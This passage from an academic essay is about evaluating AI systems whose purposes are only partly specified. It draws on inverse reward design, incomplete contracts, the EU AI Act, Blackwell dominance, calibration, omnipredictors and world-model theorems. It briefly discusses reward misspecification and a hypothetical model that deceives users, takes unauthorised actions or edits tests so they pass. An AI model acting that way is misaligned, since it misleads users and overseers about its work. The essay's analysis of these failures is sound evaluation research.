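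General-purpose systems are also less unusual than the premise implies. Kästner and colleagues point out that most specifications of ordinary software are informal and cover only part of its behaviour, and some software has no written specification. Engineers still work out which component is at fault, because they can usually write the missing part of the specification when a dispute arises. Writing the missing part is harder for captions, but the example of ordinary software shows that a purpose doesn't have to be fully specified before anyone can judge a system by it.

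An incomplete purpose can still rule some systems in or out, so the conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true. Suppose a practice requires 95% of summaries to be "complete" but hasn't decided whether a complete summary must include the length of the hospital stay. If a system's summaries are complete in 97% of cases on the strict reading and 99% on the lenient one, it passes on both, and the practice doesn't need to settle the meaning. If the practice requires 98%, the system passes only on the lenient reading, so there is no answer until someone chooses between them. In the captioning competition, "A blender sitting on top of a cake" was a bad caption on any sensible reading, since the photograph showed no blender.

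There are facts about whether a chatbot is adequate for particular uses, even though there may be no fact about whether it's adequate in general. There is also a fact about whether it's adequate for a partly specified purpose if every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same verdict. This is hard to apply in practice because the company has to decide whether to release the chatbot before it knows how people will use it.

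### When the makers don't know the users

Wallis (2026) discusses a similar difficulty in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, which criticises Bokulich and Parker's proposal that scientists judge data by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis argues that adequacy may not be a good tool for evaluating data when some people generate the data and others use them. The paper's example is microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes such as those in the human gut.

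Microbiome researchers use software to identify the microbes in a sample from fragments of DNA. Someone has to decide which fragments are evidence of a microbe and which are noise. Suppose a laboratory discards any sequence that appears fewer than ten times. This would suit a user comparing the common species in two groups of patients, but not one looking for a rare pathogen. Neither the laboratory nor the user can judge whether the data are adequate without knowing both what the data will be used for and what was discarded.

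In the same field, Potiron's *Data, Measurement, and Causality* suggests letting the purpose of an inquiry guide the choice between measures of microbial diversity. This is compatible with Wallis's position, because a researcher who both chooses the measure and carries out the inquiry knows the purpose, so the separation that worries Wallis doesn't arise.

As a possible answer, Bokulich and Parker recommend that data come with a record of why people collected them and any processing since. They give the example of a scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid impact coincided with the extinction of the dinosaurs. If she dates both events by the same method, she can find out even if both dates are wrong by several million years, because the error is the same in each. The comparison fails if she uses methods with different errors. A later user who knows how each date was obtained can therefore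 tell which comparisons are safe.

They also define a kind of adequacy that depends on whether the user has the knowledge and tools to achieve the purpose with the data in some coherent way. Suppose a meteorologist's yearly total from a rain gauge is 8% too low because wind kept some of the rain out. That is good enough if she needs to be within 10%, but not within 5%. If she has wind records and a reliable equation for the loss, she can correct the readings, and the same data may then be adequate for the stricter purpose. The people who maintain the gauge could therefore state what a user would need for each purpose without knowing who the users will be.

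Users can also run their own tests. Shaun Marcott and his colleagues combined 73 published temperature records to compare recent global temperatures with those of the past 11,300 years. They worried that their method smoothed out short warm periods, which would make the present look more unusual than it is. So they applied the method to artificial data with known short-term variation and measured how much of that variation it lost. After correcting for this, they estimated that recent temperatures were warmer than about 72% of the period, rather than 82%.

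This answer works where the records exist, but in microbiome research they often don't. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* looked for what scientists discard as junk and found that published papers are not transparent about such decisions. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers and found that problems with these records and with processing hinder many of them. Wallis therefore seems right that adequacy can be a poor guide in practice, even though there may be a fact about whether the data are adequate for each user.

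The problem is probably worse for learned systems. A laboratory could in principle list every step of its processing. The developers of a neural network can list its training data and methods, but not the simplifications it learned in training. A hospital that adopts someone else's language model may therefore need to run its own tests, even if the documentation is excellent.

### Judging the purpose as well as the system

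One extension of the adequacy view is to evaluate purposes themselves. It grew out of a case study of scientists who use fossil and other ecological records to predict how coral reefs will respond to climate change. A purpose is productive if achieving it serves some further aim, and plausible if, among other things, people can get data adequate for achieving it. For example, predicting the exact coral cover on one reef in 2080 might be very productive for that reef's managers but hardly plausible. Learning which kinds of reef recovered from past warming might be less productive but much more plausible.

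Scientists then try a purpose, find out what the data can support, and adjust one or the other. This approach suits partly specified purposes well, because the further aim a purpose serves can fill some of the gaps. If a practice wants summaries so that GPs act on changes in treatment, a missing dose matters more than a missing admission date, and the evaluator can propose weighting the errors accordingly.

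The two standards also limit each other. An evaluator who looks only at plausibility might keep weakening the purpose until the system meets it, as Oreskes and colleagues worried. Productivity prevents this, because the weaker purpose still has to serve the further aim. A summariser that reliably extracts only the patient's name and address achieves a very plausible purpose but is useless to a GP who wants to know which treatment to change.

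This only partly answers their complaint that a model can be adequate for regulations that are themselves inadequate. An evaluator can now criticise the regulations for, for example, failing to protect people from radiation. But someone could question that aim or dispute how much protection is enough. At some point people have to agree on an aim or accept that they disagree.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

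A different approach is to treat the stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the real goal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues take this approach to a robot's reward function, a rule that assigns points to what the robot does. Designers choose the rule with certain situations in mind, and it may work well in those but badly in others.

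In the main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her scoring rule doesn't mention it. The robot loses no points for crossing lava, so if it follows the rule literally, it will drive in.

Write w* for the reward function that Alice really wants, w̃ for the one she wrote, and M̃ for the situations she had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

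P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*).

The last term is how probable each possible intention was before Alice wrote anything. The term before it is how probable it is that she would write w̃ if she wanted w*. The paper assumes that designers tend to write rules that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average value, judged by w*, of what a robot following w̃ would do in M̃, and β measures how good designers are at choosing rules.

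Alice's situations contained both dirt and grass. If she had preferred grass, her rule would have sent the robot the wrong way in those situations, so the rule is good evidence that she prefers dirt. But none of her situations contained lava. The rule leads to the same behaviour in those situations whether she thinks lava is harmless or terrible, so it's equally probable either way. The robot should therefore be as uncertain about lava as it was before it read the rule.

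Suppose that crossing the lava takes 4 steps and going round it takes 8, at a cost of 1 per step. The robot starts with a 10% chance that an unfamiliar surface will destroy it, which would cost 1,000. The expected cost of crossing is then

4 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104,

compared with 8 for going round. It's better to go round unless the chance of destruction is below 0.4%. The paper uses a more cautious rule than this. It draws a sample of reward functions that Alice might have wanted and picks the route whose worst result across the sample is best. In its simulations, robots that planned this way crossed lava much less often than robots that followed the written rule, including in a version where they had only raw sensor readings instead of labels for each kind of ground.

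The method makes a robot cautious about everything new, including things its designer would have liked. If the strange surface is a freshly paved road, the robot wastes four steps, and if every route crosses something new, it may have no route it considers safe. The method also relies on Alice's rule being good in the situations she thought of, so if she wrote it carelessly, the robot draws confident conclusions from a mistake.

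An evaluator can use this reasoning without the mathematics. If a supplier's purpose statement doesn't mention some kind of case, the evaluator should find out whether the supplier's examples included any. Suppose the supplier of a summariser tested it on hundreds of letters, none of them about patients who had asked for a diagnosis to be kept from their family. If the purpose statement doesn't mention confidentiality, that doesn't show that the supplier considered it and decided it didn't matter. The evaluator should test the summariser on such letters or exclude them from its use.

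### Filling the gaps from outside

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with unstated limits. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every situation. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee every situation, writing the terms takes time, and a court can't always check whether someone has kept them. Contracts still work fairly well because laws, customs and shared expectations fill many of the gaps.

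Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They use the example of a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its way, and the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human worker with the same written instructions would walk round the vase, knowing that employers expect people not to break things and that breaking it would have consequences. That expectation is in effect an unwritten term of the worker's contract, and it is missing from the robot's reward.

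They conclude that designers can't solve the problem just by writing longer reward functions, and that machines will need some way of learning and responding to the norms around them. That is still a research programme. More immediately, an evaluator can use the comparison to find out what a purpose statement has left out. The practice could ask what it would dismiss a human summariser for. The answers might include showing letters to a friend, changing the hospital's records and hiding a mistake, and the practice could test the system for each.

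This works best where norms are clear and widely shared, as they are for patient confidentiality. Norms are less helpful when they conflict. A family in one country may expect a doctor to tell them about a relative's cancer, while a patient in another would see that as a serious breach of trust. A system used in both countries can't meet both expectations without information about where it is and whom it serves, so somebody has to choose which expectation it should meet and record that choice.

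Economists have also found that what an incomplete contract rewards can make it work worse. If a school pays teachers only for their pupils' test results, teachers have a reason to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weakening the reward for what is easy to measure can be better than paying strongly for it.

### What strong optimisation does to an incomplete goal

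Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result for machines. In their model, people care about L different features of the world, but the goal they give a machine mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. They assume that:

- people are better off with more of any feature, if the others stay the same;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another;
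- the machine's goal increases with each feature it mentions and ignores the rest;
- the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level, because those features use resources that could raise the machine's score. The paper also works out exactly when this makes people worse off without limit, whichever features the goal mentions. Roughly, this happens when no gain in the mentioned features can make up for losing the others.

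The harm can arrive late, as an example shows. Suppose a GP needs a summary of up to 150 words that covers diagnoses, medicines and follow-up. Each extra word on a topic is worth less than the one before, so let the summary's value to the GP be the sum of the natural logarithms of the three topics' word counts. The developers score the system only on the number of words it writes about diagnoses.

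| Stage | Diagnoses | Medicines | Follow-up | Value to the GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 words | 40 words | 40 words | 11.1 |
| Spare words used up | 70 | 40 | 40 | 11.6 |
| Further tuning | 130 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Still further | 148 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |

The developers' score rises at every stage, but the GP benefits only at first, while the system is using the 30 spare words. After that, the GP loses as more words go to diagnoses and fewer to the other topics. An evaluator who tested only the first improvement would have concluded that the score was a good guide, so it is worth testing the unscored qualities again after each round of tuning.

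The theorem describes what happens in the long run, but real developers stop tuning at some point. The value to a GP also can't fall without limit, as it does in this formula when a word count approaches zero, because the GP can stop using the summaries. The theorem applies where the goals being tuned for and those left out compete for something scarce. If correct doses and correct diagnoses both depend on reading the letter properly, tuning for one may improve the other.

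Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to do better. One is to have the machine keep the unmentioned features unchanged while it improves the others. It must detect all the features that matter, but it doesn't need to know how much each one is worth. The other is to let people revise the goal regularly, before the losses outweigh the gains. For the summariser, this could mean asking GPs every month what is missing and pausing changes until the developers have added it to the score.

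### How EU law assigns a purpose

Legislators also have to act without a complete statement of purpose. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The Act takes the purpose from the provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a company can't promise customers a system that screens job applicants and then rely on a manual that restricts it to office research.

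This definition would let a company escape responsibility for predictable misuse by describing a narrow purpose, so the Act adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk will have to assess the risks of both the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. If the summariser were in that class, its supplier would probably have to consider the risk that GPs would stop opening the full letters, even if the instructions told them to open every one.

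A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme so easily. The Act defines it as a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Its provider must produce documentation, including information for companies that build products with the model. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test them and reduce those risks. But the Act doesn't require providers to show that a model is adequate for each of its tasks, and it leaves most of the judgment about particular uses until later.

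Article 25 settles who makes that judgment when the purpose changes. Suppose a recruitment agency takes a general assistant that isn't classed as high-risk and adapts it to filter job applications, which is a high-risk use. The agency then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate and supply the information the agency needs. It doesn't have to hand over documents if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

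This arrangement gives the duty to whoever knows the purpose, which answers the argument that a general-purpose system has no purpose to judge it by. It does less to solve Wallis's problem, because the agency knows what it wants from the system but may know little about how the system works. The duty to cooperate is meant to give the agency that information, but the exception can leave the agency without it. Some cases will also be borderline. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five is using it to filter applicants, but it isn't obvious that one person's request changes the system's intended purpose.

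### Limits that apply to almost any use

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model. In internal tests the model does most tasks very well, but it sometimes deceives its users and sometimes does things they haven't authorised, and neither fault is a lack of ability.

Few customers would think to write these limits into a purpose statement. Someone who asks a model to repair a program doesn't add that it should leave other people's computers alone and report truthfully what it did. But the limits apply whether the customer wants a repaired program, a market analysis or a translation. A company can therefore judge a model unfit for general release without knowing how customers will use it, as long as the model's failure would be a fault in nearly all of those uses. The company might still accept the model for a narrower use with strict restrictions on what it can access.

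Such limits can be vague too, because people disagree about what a user has authorised. If a user asks a model to make a program's tests pass, some people would say the model may edit the tests and others would call that cheating. An evaluator could start with cases that are violations under any interpretation, such as using a password the user never supplied, and report the disputed cases separately.

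## Judging a system for many purposes at once

A company that sells a screening system to fifty clinics may know the range of purposes the system will serve but not each clinic's purpose. Each clinic sets its own r, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved several results about what an evaluator who knows only that range can guarantee.

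### When one system is better for everyone

The simplest guarantee would be that one system is better than another for every purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is true of two sources of information. A source is anything whose signal depends on the state of the world, such as a test that flags or clears a patient. A garbling of a source is its signal with added noise that doesn't depend on the state of the world. If a clerk loses one in ten of system A's flags at random, the clinic receives a garbling of A.

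By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, explains that this covers every way of counting losses and every prior belief about the states. When the condition holds, the first source is said to dominate the second.

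It is easy to see why a garbled source is never better than the original, since anyone with the original can add the noise themselves and copy whatever a user of the garbled source does. More surprisingly, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if a second source isn't a garbling of the first, the second is strictly better for some decision problem.

The theorem assumes that people make the best use of a signal, which may mean ignoring it. In the screening example, A misses 10 of 100 ill people and raises 180 false alarms among 900 healthy ones. After the clerk's losses, the clinic has 19 misses and 162 false alarms on average. At r = 1, the clinic should treat nobody, because the total harm is then only 100. The noise helps only if the clinic instead treats everyone flagged, which makes the total harm 190 with A and 181 with the garbled version.

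When there are only two states, such as ill and healthy, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, as Blackwell (1953) noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. Suppose system A finds 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, while system B finds 70% and wrongly flags 5%. A clinic with A could match B's false alarm rate by discarding three quarters of A's flags at random, but it would then find only 22.5% of ill people. A clinic with B could match A's false alarm rate by randomly flagging some of the people B cleared, but it would then find about 75% of ill people, well short of A's 90%. Neither system is a garbling of the other, so neither is better for all purposes.

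The theorem does support releasing a network's score rather than a yes-or-no answer. If A and B are the same network with different cutoffs, the score dominates both, provided customers can interpret it.

But more information isn't always better. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that usefulness depends on how much of the information is relevant to the decision. A patient's exact date of birth contains more information than a single flag, but it may be much less useful for deciding on treatment. The Blackwell order doesn't rank many pairs of sources, such as A and B. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes a different order for robust decision-making that can compare more pairs.

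### What calibration adds

Blackwell's theorem assumes that users know what each signal means. Taking a forecast of 70% at face value can be a mistake, because the stated probability can be wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 70%, and likewise for every other probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance when the true chance is 60%, and the event costs an unprotected person 1. Protection that costs c is worth buying when the probability is above c. Someone whose protection costs 0.5 would buy it at either probability, so they lose nothing from the error. Someone whose protection costs 0.65 buys it because of the forecast, but going without would have cost only 0.60 on average, so they lose an average of 0.05 each time.

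The error harms only users whose protection costs between 0.60 and 0.70, and none of them loses more than 0.10 each time. An evaluator can ignore it if the only user's protection costs 0.5. If users' costs could be anywhere between 0 and 1, some may fall between 0.60 and 0.70, so the error matters.

Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the amount a user would have gained from a standing change of plan, such as never buying protection when the forecast is 70%. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no one who relies on them alone has any swap regret, a result that *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that a user's swap regret equals what the user would gain if someone recalibrated the forecasts. For the person whose protection costs 0.65, that is 0.05 per forecast of 70%. Hu and Wu's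 Calibration Decision Loss is the largest swap regret over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a low value means that every user facing such a decision has low swap regret.

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A screening system that predicts a 10% chance of illness for every patient is calibrated in a clinic where 10% are ill, but it can't help anyone decide whom to treat. A system for unknown users needs to be both informative and calibrated. Calibration is often easier to repair, because an evaluator with enough data can find that events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time and relabel those forecasts as 60%.

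### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

Evaluators often summarise forecasts with a scoring rule, which gives a penalty for each forecast p and outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − x)².

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. The Brier score shows how the two are connected. Let R_c be what someone with protection cost c loses by following the forecast instead of knowing the outcome in advance. If the event happens, people with c above p lack protection and lose 1 − c more than they needed to. If it doesn't happen, people with c below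 p have wasted c. Averaging over every c from 0 to 1 gives

∫ R_c(p, x) dc = (p − x)² / 2.

The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss across users spread evenly over all thresholds. Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, weights each threshold c by 1 / (c(1 − c)), so users with thresholds near 0 or 1 count the most.

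Scoring rules give another way to understand dominance, since one experiment is at least as good as another for a set of questions if and only if it does at least as well on every proper scoring rule (Pruss 2025). The choice of weights affects which source is better only when neither dominates the other, and choosing a scoring rule then amounts to choosing whose decisions count.

A good average can hide a bad result for particular users. The Brier score gives only a twentieth of its weight to clinics with thresholds between 5% and 10%. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Brier score favours the forecaster that serves a user worse. Translated to weather, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is right on 80% of them. This forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25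 from saying 50% every day.

Suppose someone has to bet every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Someone who hears "50%" every day always bets on rain and earns 0.40 a day on average. Someone who trusts the forecaster earns only 0.30, despite the forecaster's better Brier score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, some user can earn less by trusting the forecaster with the better score.

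Recalibration fixes this case. It rains on 80% of the days when the forecaster says 100% and on 20% of the days when the forecaster says 0%. If these figures replace the forecasts, betting on rain is the better choice even at 20%, and the bettor earns 0.40 again.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues propose a measure for a forecaster who doesn't know the users. Let β be the share of occasions on which the event happened. For a scoring rule ℓ, the forecaster's regret is

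Reg_ℓ = Σ ℓ(p_t, x_t) − Σ ℓ(β, x_t),

which compares the actual forecasts with saying β every time. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all proper scoring rules whose penalties lie between −1 and 1. Every user with bounded payoffs corresponds to such a rule.

Every user's average regret shrinks towards zero if and only if the U-calibration error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. In that case, no user does noticeably worse in the long run by trusting the forecasts than by knowing only how common the event is.

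Calibrated forecasts meet this standard, because no user's regret can exceed four times the usual measure of calibration error. But calibration isn't necessary. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% every day and moves each forecast towards what actually happens by a different tiny amount. These changes harm no user, but they make every forecast different, so the usual measure, which groups identical forecasts, gives a huge error.

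Evaluators can also check thresholds one by one instead of trying every scoring rule. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded proper rule is essentially a mixture of V-shaped rules, each of which concerns a single threshold. The worst regret over V-shaped rules is at least half the full U-calibration error. This approach resembles decision curve analysis, which compares a model at each threshold with treating everybody and with treating nobody. Someone who knew only how common the disease is would choose one of those two options.

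The guarantee is weak for each user, though it covers many of them. A forecaster who always says β has no regret but is useless for deciding whom to treat. The guarantee also assumes that users take the forecast at face value and choose the response that maximizes their own payoffs. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some user badly.

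*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) provides a stronger guarantee, with a forecasting method that keeps swap regret low for every user at once. After T forecasts, the average swap regret is at most proportional to log T / √T, which is close to the best possible rate.

### Omnipredictors

Clinics usually want a system that is about as good for their purpose as one trained specially for it, not just one that does no harm compared with knowing the base rate. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) showed how one predictor can offer this for many purposes. Its example is predicting whether someone has an infectious disease. The same prediction might help decide whether that person can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and later whether to give them a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

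The definition has three ingredients. L is a set of loss functions, one for each possible purpose. C is a set of rules to compete with, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The small number δ is the permitted shortfall. A predictor f, which gives a probability for each input x, is an omnipredictor if for every loss ℓ in L there is a function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ,

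where y is the true outcome and the minimum is over all rules c in C. The function k turns the probability into an action. For a clinic, it is the rule "treat if the probability is above 1 / (1 + r)". A clinic that settles on its r next year can apply this rule without retraining anything, and it will do almost as well as if someone had picked the best rule in C for that r.

Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors through multicalibration, which researchers had developed to prevent unfair treatment of subgroups. It requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. In their version, people who receive the same prediction form a group, and within each group the rules in C must have almost no remaining correlation with the outcome. If the covariance is at most α on average, the loss functions are convex, and none of them changes faster than a rate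 B, then

δ = 2αB,

plus a small extra term for some losses. For the clinics, B is equal to r when r is at least 1 and a false alarm costs 1. With α = 0.001 and r = 20, the shortfall is at most 0.04 per person, or 40 false alarms per 1,000 people. That is modest next to A's total cost of 380. At r = 100, the permitted shortfall is 200. The same predictor therefore gives a weaker promise, in false alarms, to a clinic with more at stake.

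The guarantee also depends on the choice of C, as one of the paper's counterexamples shows. Put in medical terms, suppose there are three symptoms, all combinations are equally common, and people are ill exactly when they have none or two of them. No symptom is correlated with the illness, so no weighted sum of symptoms is either. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill is therefore perfectly multicalibrated when C consists of weighted sums. But the rule "treat anyone with at least two symptoms" is right for three quarters of people, while no decision based on the 50% prediction can be right for more than half. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, which isn't in C because it applies a threshold to a weighted sum.

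Later research has extended the guarantee and reduced what it requires. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a version that also covers non-convex losses. This version requires ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy, which means the prediction errors are uncorrelated with a chosen set of tests across the whole population. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) used this to achieve the guarantee for a broad class of losses with nearly the smallest possible amount of training data. Its predictor is randomised, however, so the same patient could receive different probabilities on two occasions.

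Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so methods that achieve omniprediction through multicalibration use more data than necessary. They also gave a more direct method that uses no randomisation. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) found that multicalibration with error ε takes roughly 1/ε³ examples, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) studies how well predictors without randomness can achieve both properties.

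### Models for planning

These results concern systems whose predictions people act on. A robot that plans its own actions uses an internal model repeatedly, and an error in one step can affect the next. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out how accurate such a model has to be for a given set of purposes.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. A planner improves its estimate of a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state:

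T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)],

where s is the present state, a the action that π chooses, s′ the next state, r(s, a) the reward, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same result as the environment for all of them. It may be wrong in any way that doesn't change those results.

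Suppose when a robot vacuum cleaner drives forward from the hall, it ends up in the kitchen 50% of the time, the bathroom 30% and the bedroom 20%. Its owner wants it on a hard floor, so the kitchen and bathroom are each worth 10 and the bedroom is worth 0. The true expected value of driving forward is 8. A model with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20% also gives 8, so it is good enough for this purpose even though its probabilities for the kitchen and bathroom are far off.

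Then the owner adds a second purpose, getting to the kitchen, so reaching the kitchen is worth 10 and reaching any other room is worth 0. The true expected value is 5, but the wrong model gives 1, so it no longer qualifies. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both purposes.

Adding the purpose of getting to the bathroom would not rule out any more models. Its values are those for a hard floor minus those for the kitchen, so a model that gets both of those sets of values right also gets the bathroom values right. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a new purpose rules out more models only if its value function isn't a weighted sum of those already in the set. So how much the purposes differ matters more to an evaluator than how many there are.

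They also give a bound on how much freedom to be wrong remains. With S states, A actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of qualifying models has a dimension of at most

S × (S × A − m × k).

The dimension is the number of independent ways in which a model can vary and still qualify. With 100 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, the dimension is at most 36,000 for 10 value functions and 20,000 for 50. For 100 value functions it is zero, so only the true model qualifies.

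Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. They tested both kinds on a four-room maze, a catching game and balancing a pole on a cart. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally worked better, especially when the models had too little capacity to represent everything. The advantage depends on choosing suitable purposes in advance. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that the usual training can use capacity to model irrelevant parts of the environment.

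### What a capable agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind approached the question from the other direction in *General agents contain world models*. They asked what an agent's success at many goals implies about the accuracy of its model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
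- The agent has at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

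|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof extracts the estimate by having the agent repeatedly choose between two goals that can't both be met. For example, someone could ask a robot to try a sticky door 100 times and either open it at most 60 times or open it more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the question with other numbers in place of 60 shows where the robot's choice changes, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

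For an agent that always has at least 90% of the best possible chance, the largest permitted errors are:

| Sub-goals (n) | Error if P = 50% | Error if P = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

Longer goals force the estimate closer to the truth for both common and rare events, but the permitted error is much larger relative to the event's probability when the event is rare. At n = 101, the bound allows an agent to act as if something with a 1% chance never happens. Success at many ordinary goals is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle a rare but dangerous event correctly.

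An evaluator can also use the bound in reverse. Suppose an agent's choices imply a probability of 70% where the truth is 50%. Rearranging the formula for n = 101 gives

1 − δ ≤ 0.5 / (100 × 0.2²) = 0.125.

There must then be some goal of at most 101 sub-goals for which the agent's chance of success is no more than an eighth of the best possible. The evaluator knows a serious failure exists without having seen it. The theorem doesn't show whether any customer will pursue that goal. It also applies only if the error shows up in the agent's choices, so an error that a probe finds in its internal activity isn't enough.

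Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the immediate result of its next action, even though its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. An evaluator therefore can't infer an accurate model from success on one-step tasks, even after testing thousands of them.

Real agents won't meet the fourth assumption exactly, because they fail completely at some goals. The researchers tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, but the extracted model's average error still fell at about the rate the theorem suggests as they learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a hospital or a city has far more than 20 states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends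 the result to cases where the agent can't see everything and where randomness plays a larger part.

Value equivalence and the theorem about agents both imply that the wider the range of purposes a system must serve, the less internal error it can have. A system with a narrow purpose may be badly wrong about anything that purpose doesn't depend on. As owners add longer goals or purposes that really differ, fewer wrong models are good enough. Jacquart's argument that extending a model to new uses depends on its similarity to its target is therefore correct for the systems these theorems cover.

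Comparing their result with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to pursue many goals in one environment. For example, an agent might know that two warning lights always come on together without knowing whether one causes the other. That is enough for any goal in the present environment. But if an engineer disconnects one light, the agent can't predict what the other will do without knowing which, if either, causes the other.

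### Where the theorems stop

Each of these guarantees applies only to a specified range. Blackwell's theorem covers every decision, but only about a fixed set of states, so a source that is best for deciding who has diabetes may be useless for detecting cancer. Omnipredictors require a class of losses L and a comparison class C, value equivalence requires a set of policies and a set of value functions, and the theorem about agents requires a list of states and actions. Nobody can supply these for a general chatbot, because the list of its purposes is still incomplete at release.

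The guarantees also differ in strength. U-calibration covers every user with bounded payoffs, but guarantees only that they do about as well as they would using the base rate. An omnipredictor has to match the best of a set of rules, but only for the losses in L. Value equivalence with every policy and every value function guarantees correct planning for any purpose, but only a perfect model can provide it. An evaluator who wants to cover more purposes must either accept a weaker guarantee for each or require a more accurate system.

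### Averaging, the worst case and approved uses

Even with the range written down, an evaluator has to decide how to combine the results for different purposes. Suppose some clinics have r = 4 and the rest have r = 20. The costs per 1,000 people are:

| Clinic | System A | System B | Extra cost of the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 4 | 220 | 165 | 55 with A |
| r = 20 | 380 | 645 | 265 with B |

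One option is to average the cost over all the clinics. A has the lower average cost if more than about 17% of clinics have r = 20, and otherwise B does. Averaging suits a supplier that knows its customers and can accept some losses among them. But the supplier must know the share of each kind of clinic, and averaging treats a false alarm as equally bad everywhere. If 10% of clinics have r = 20, B has the lower average cost, although each of those clinics has a cost 265 higher than under A, while each of the others saves 55.

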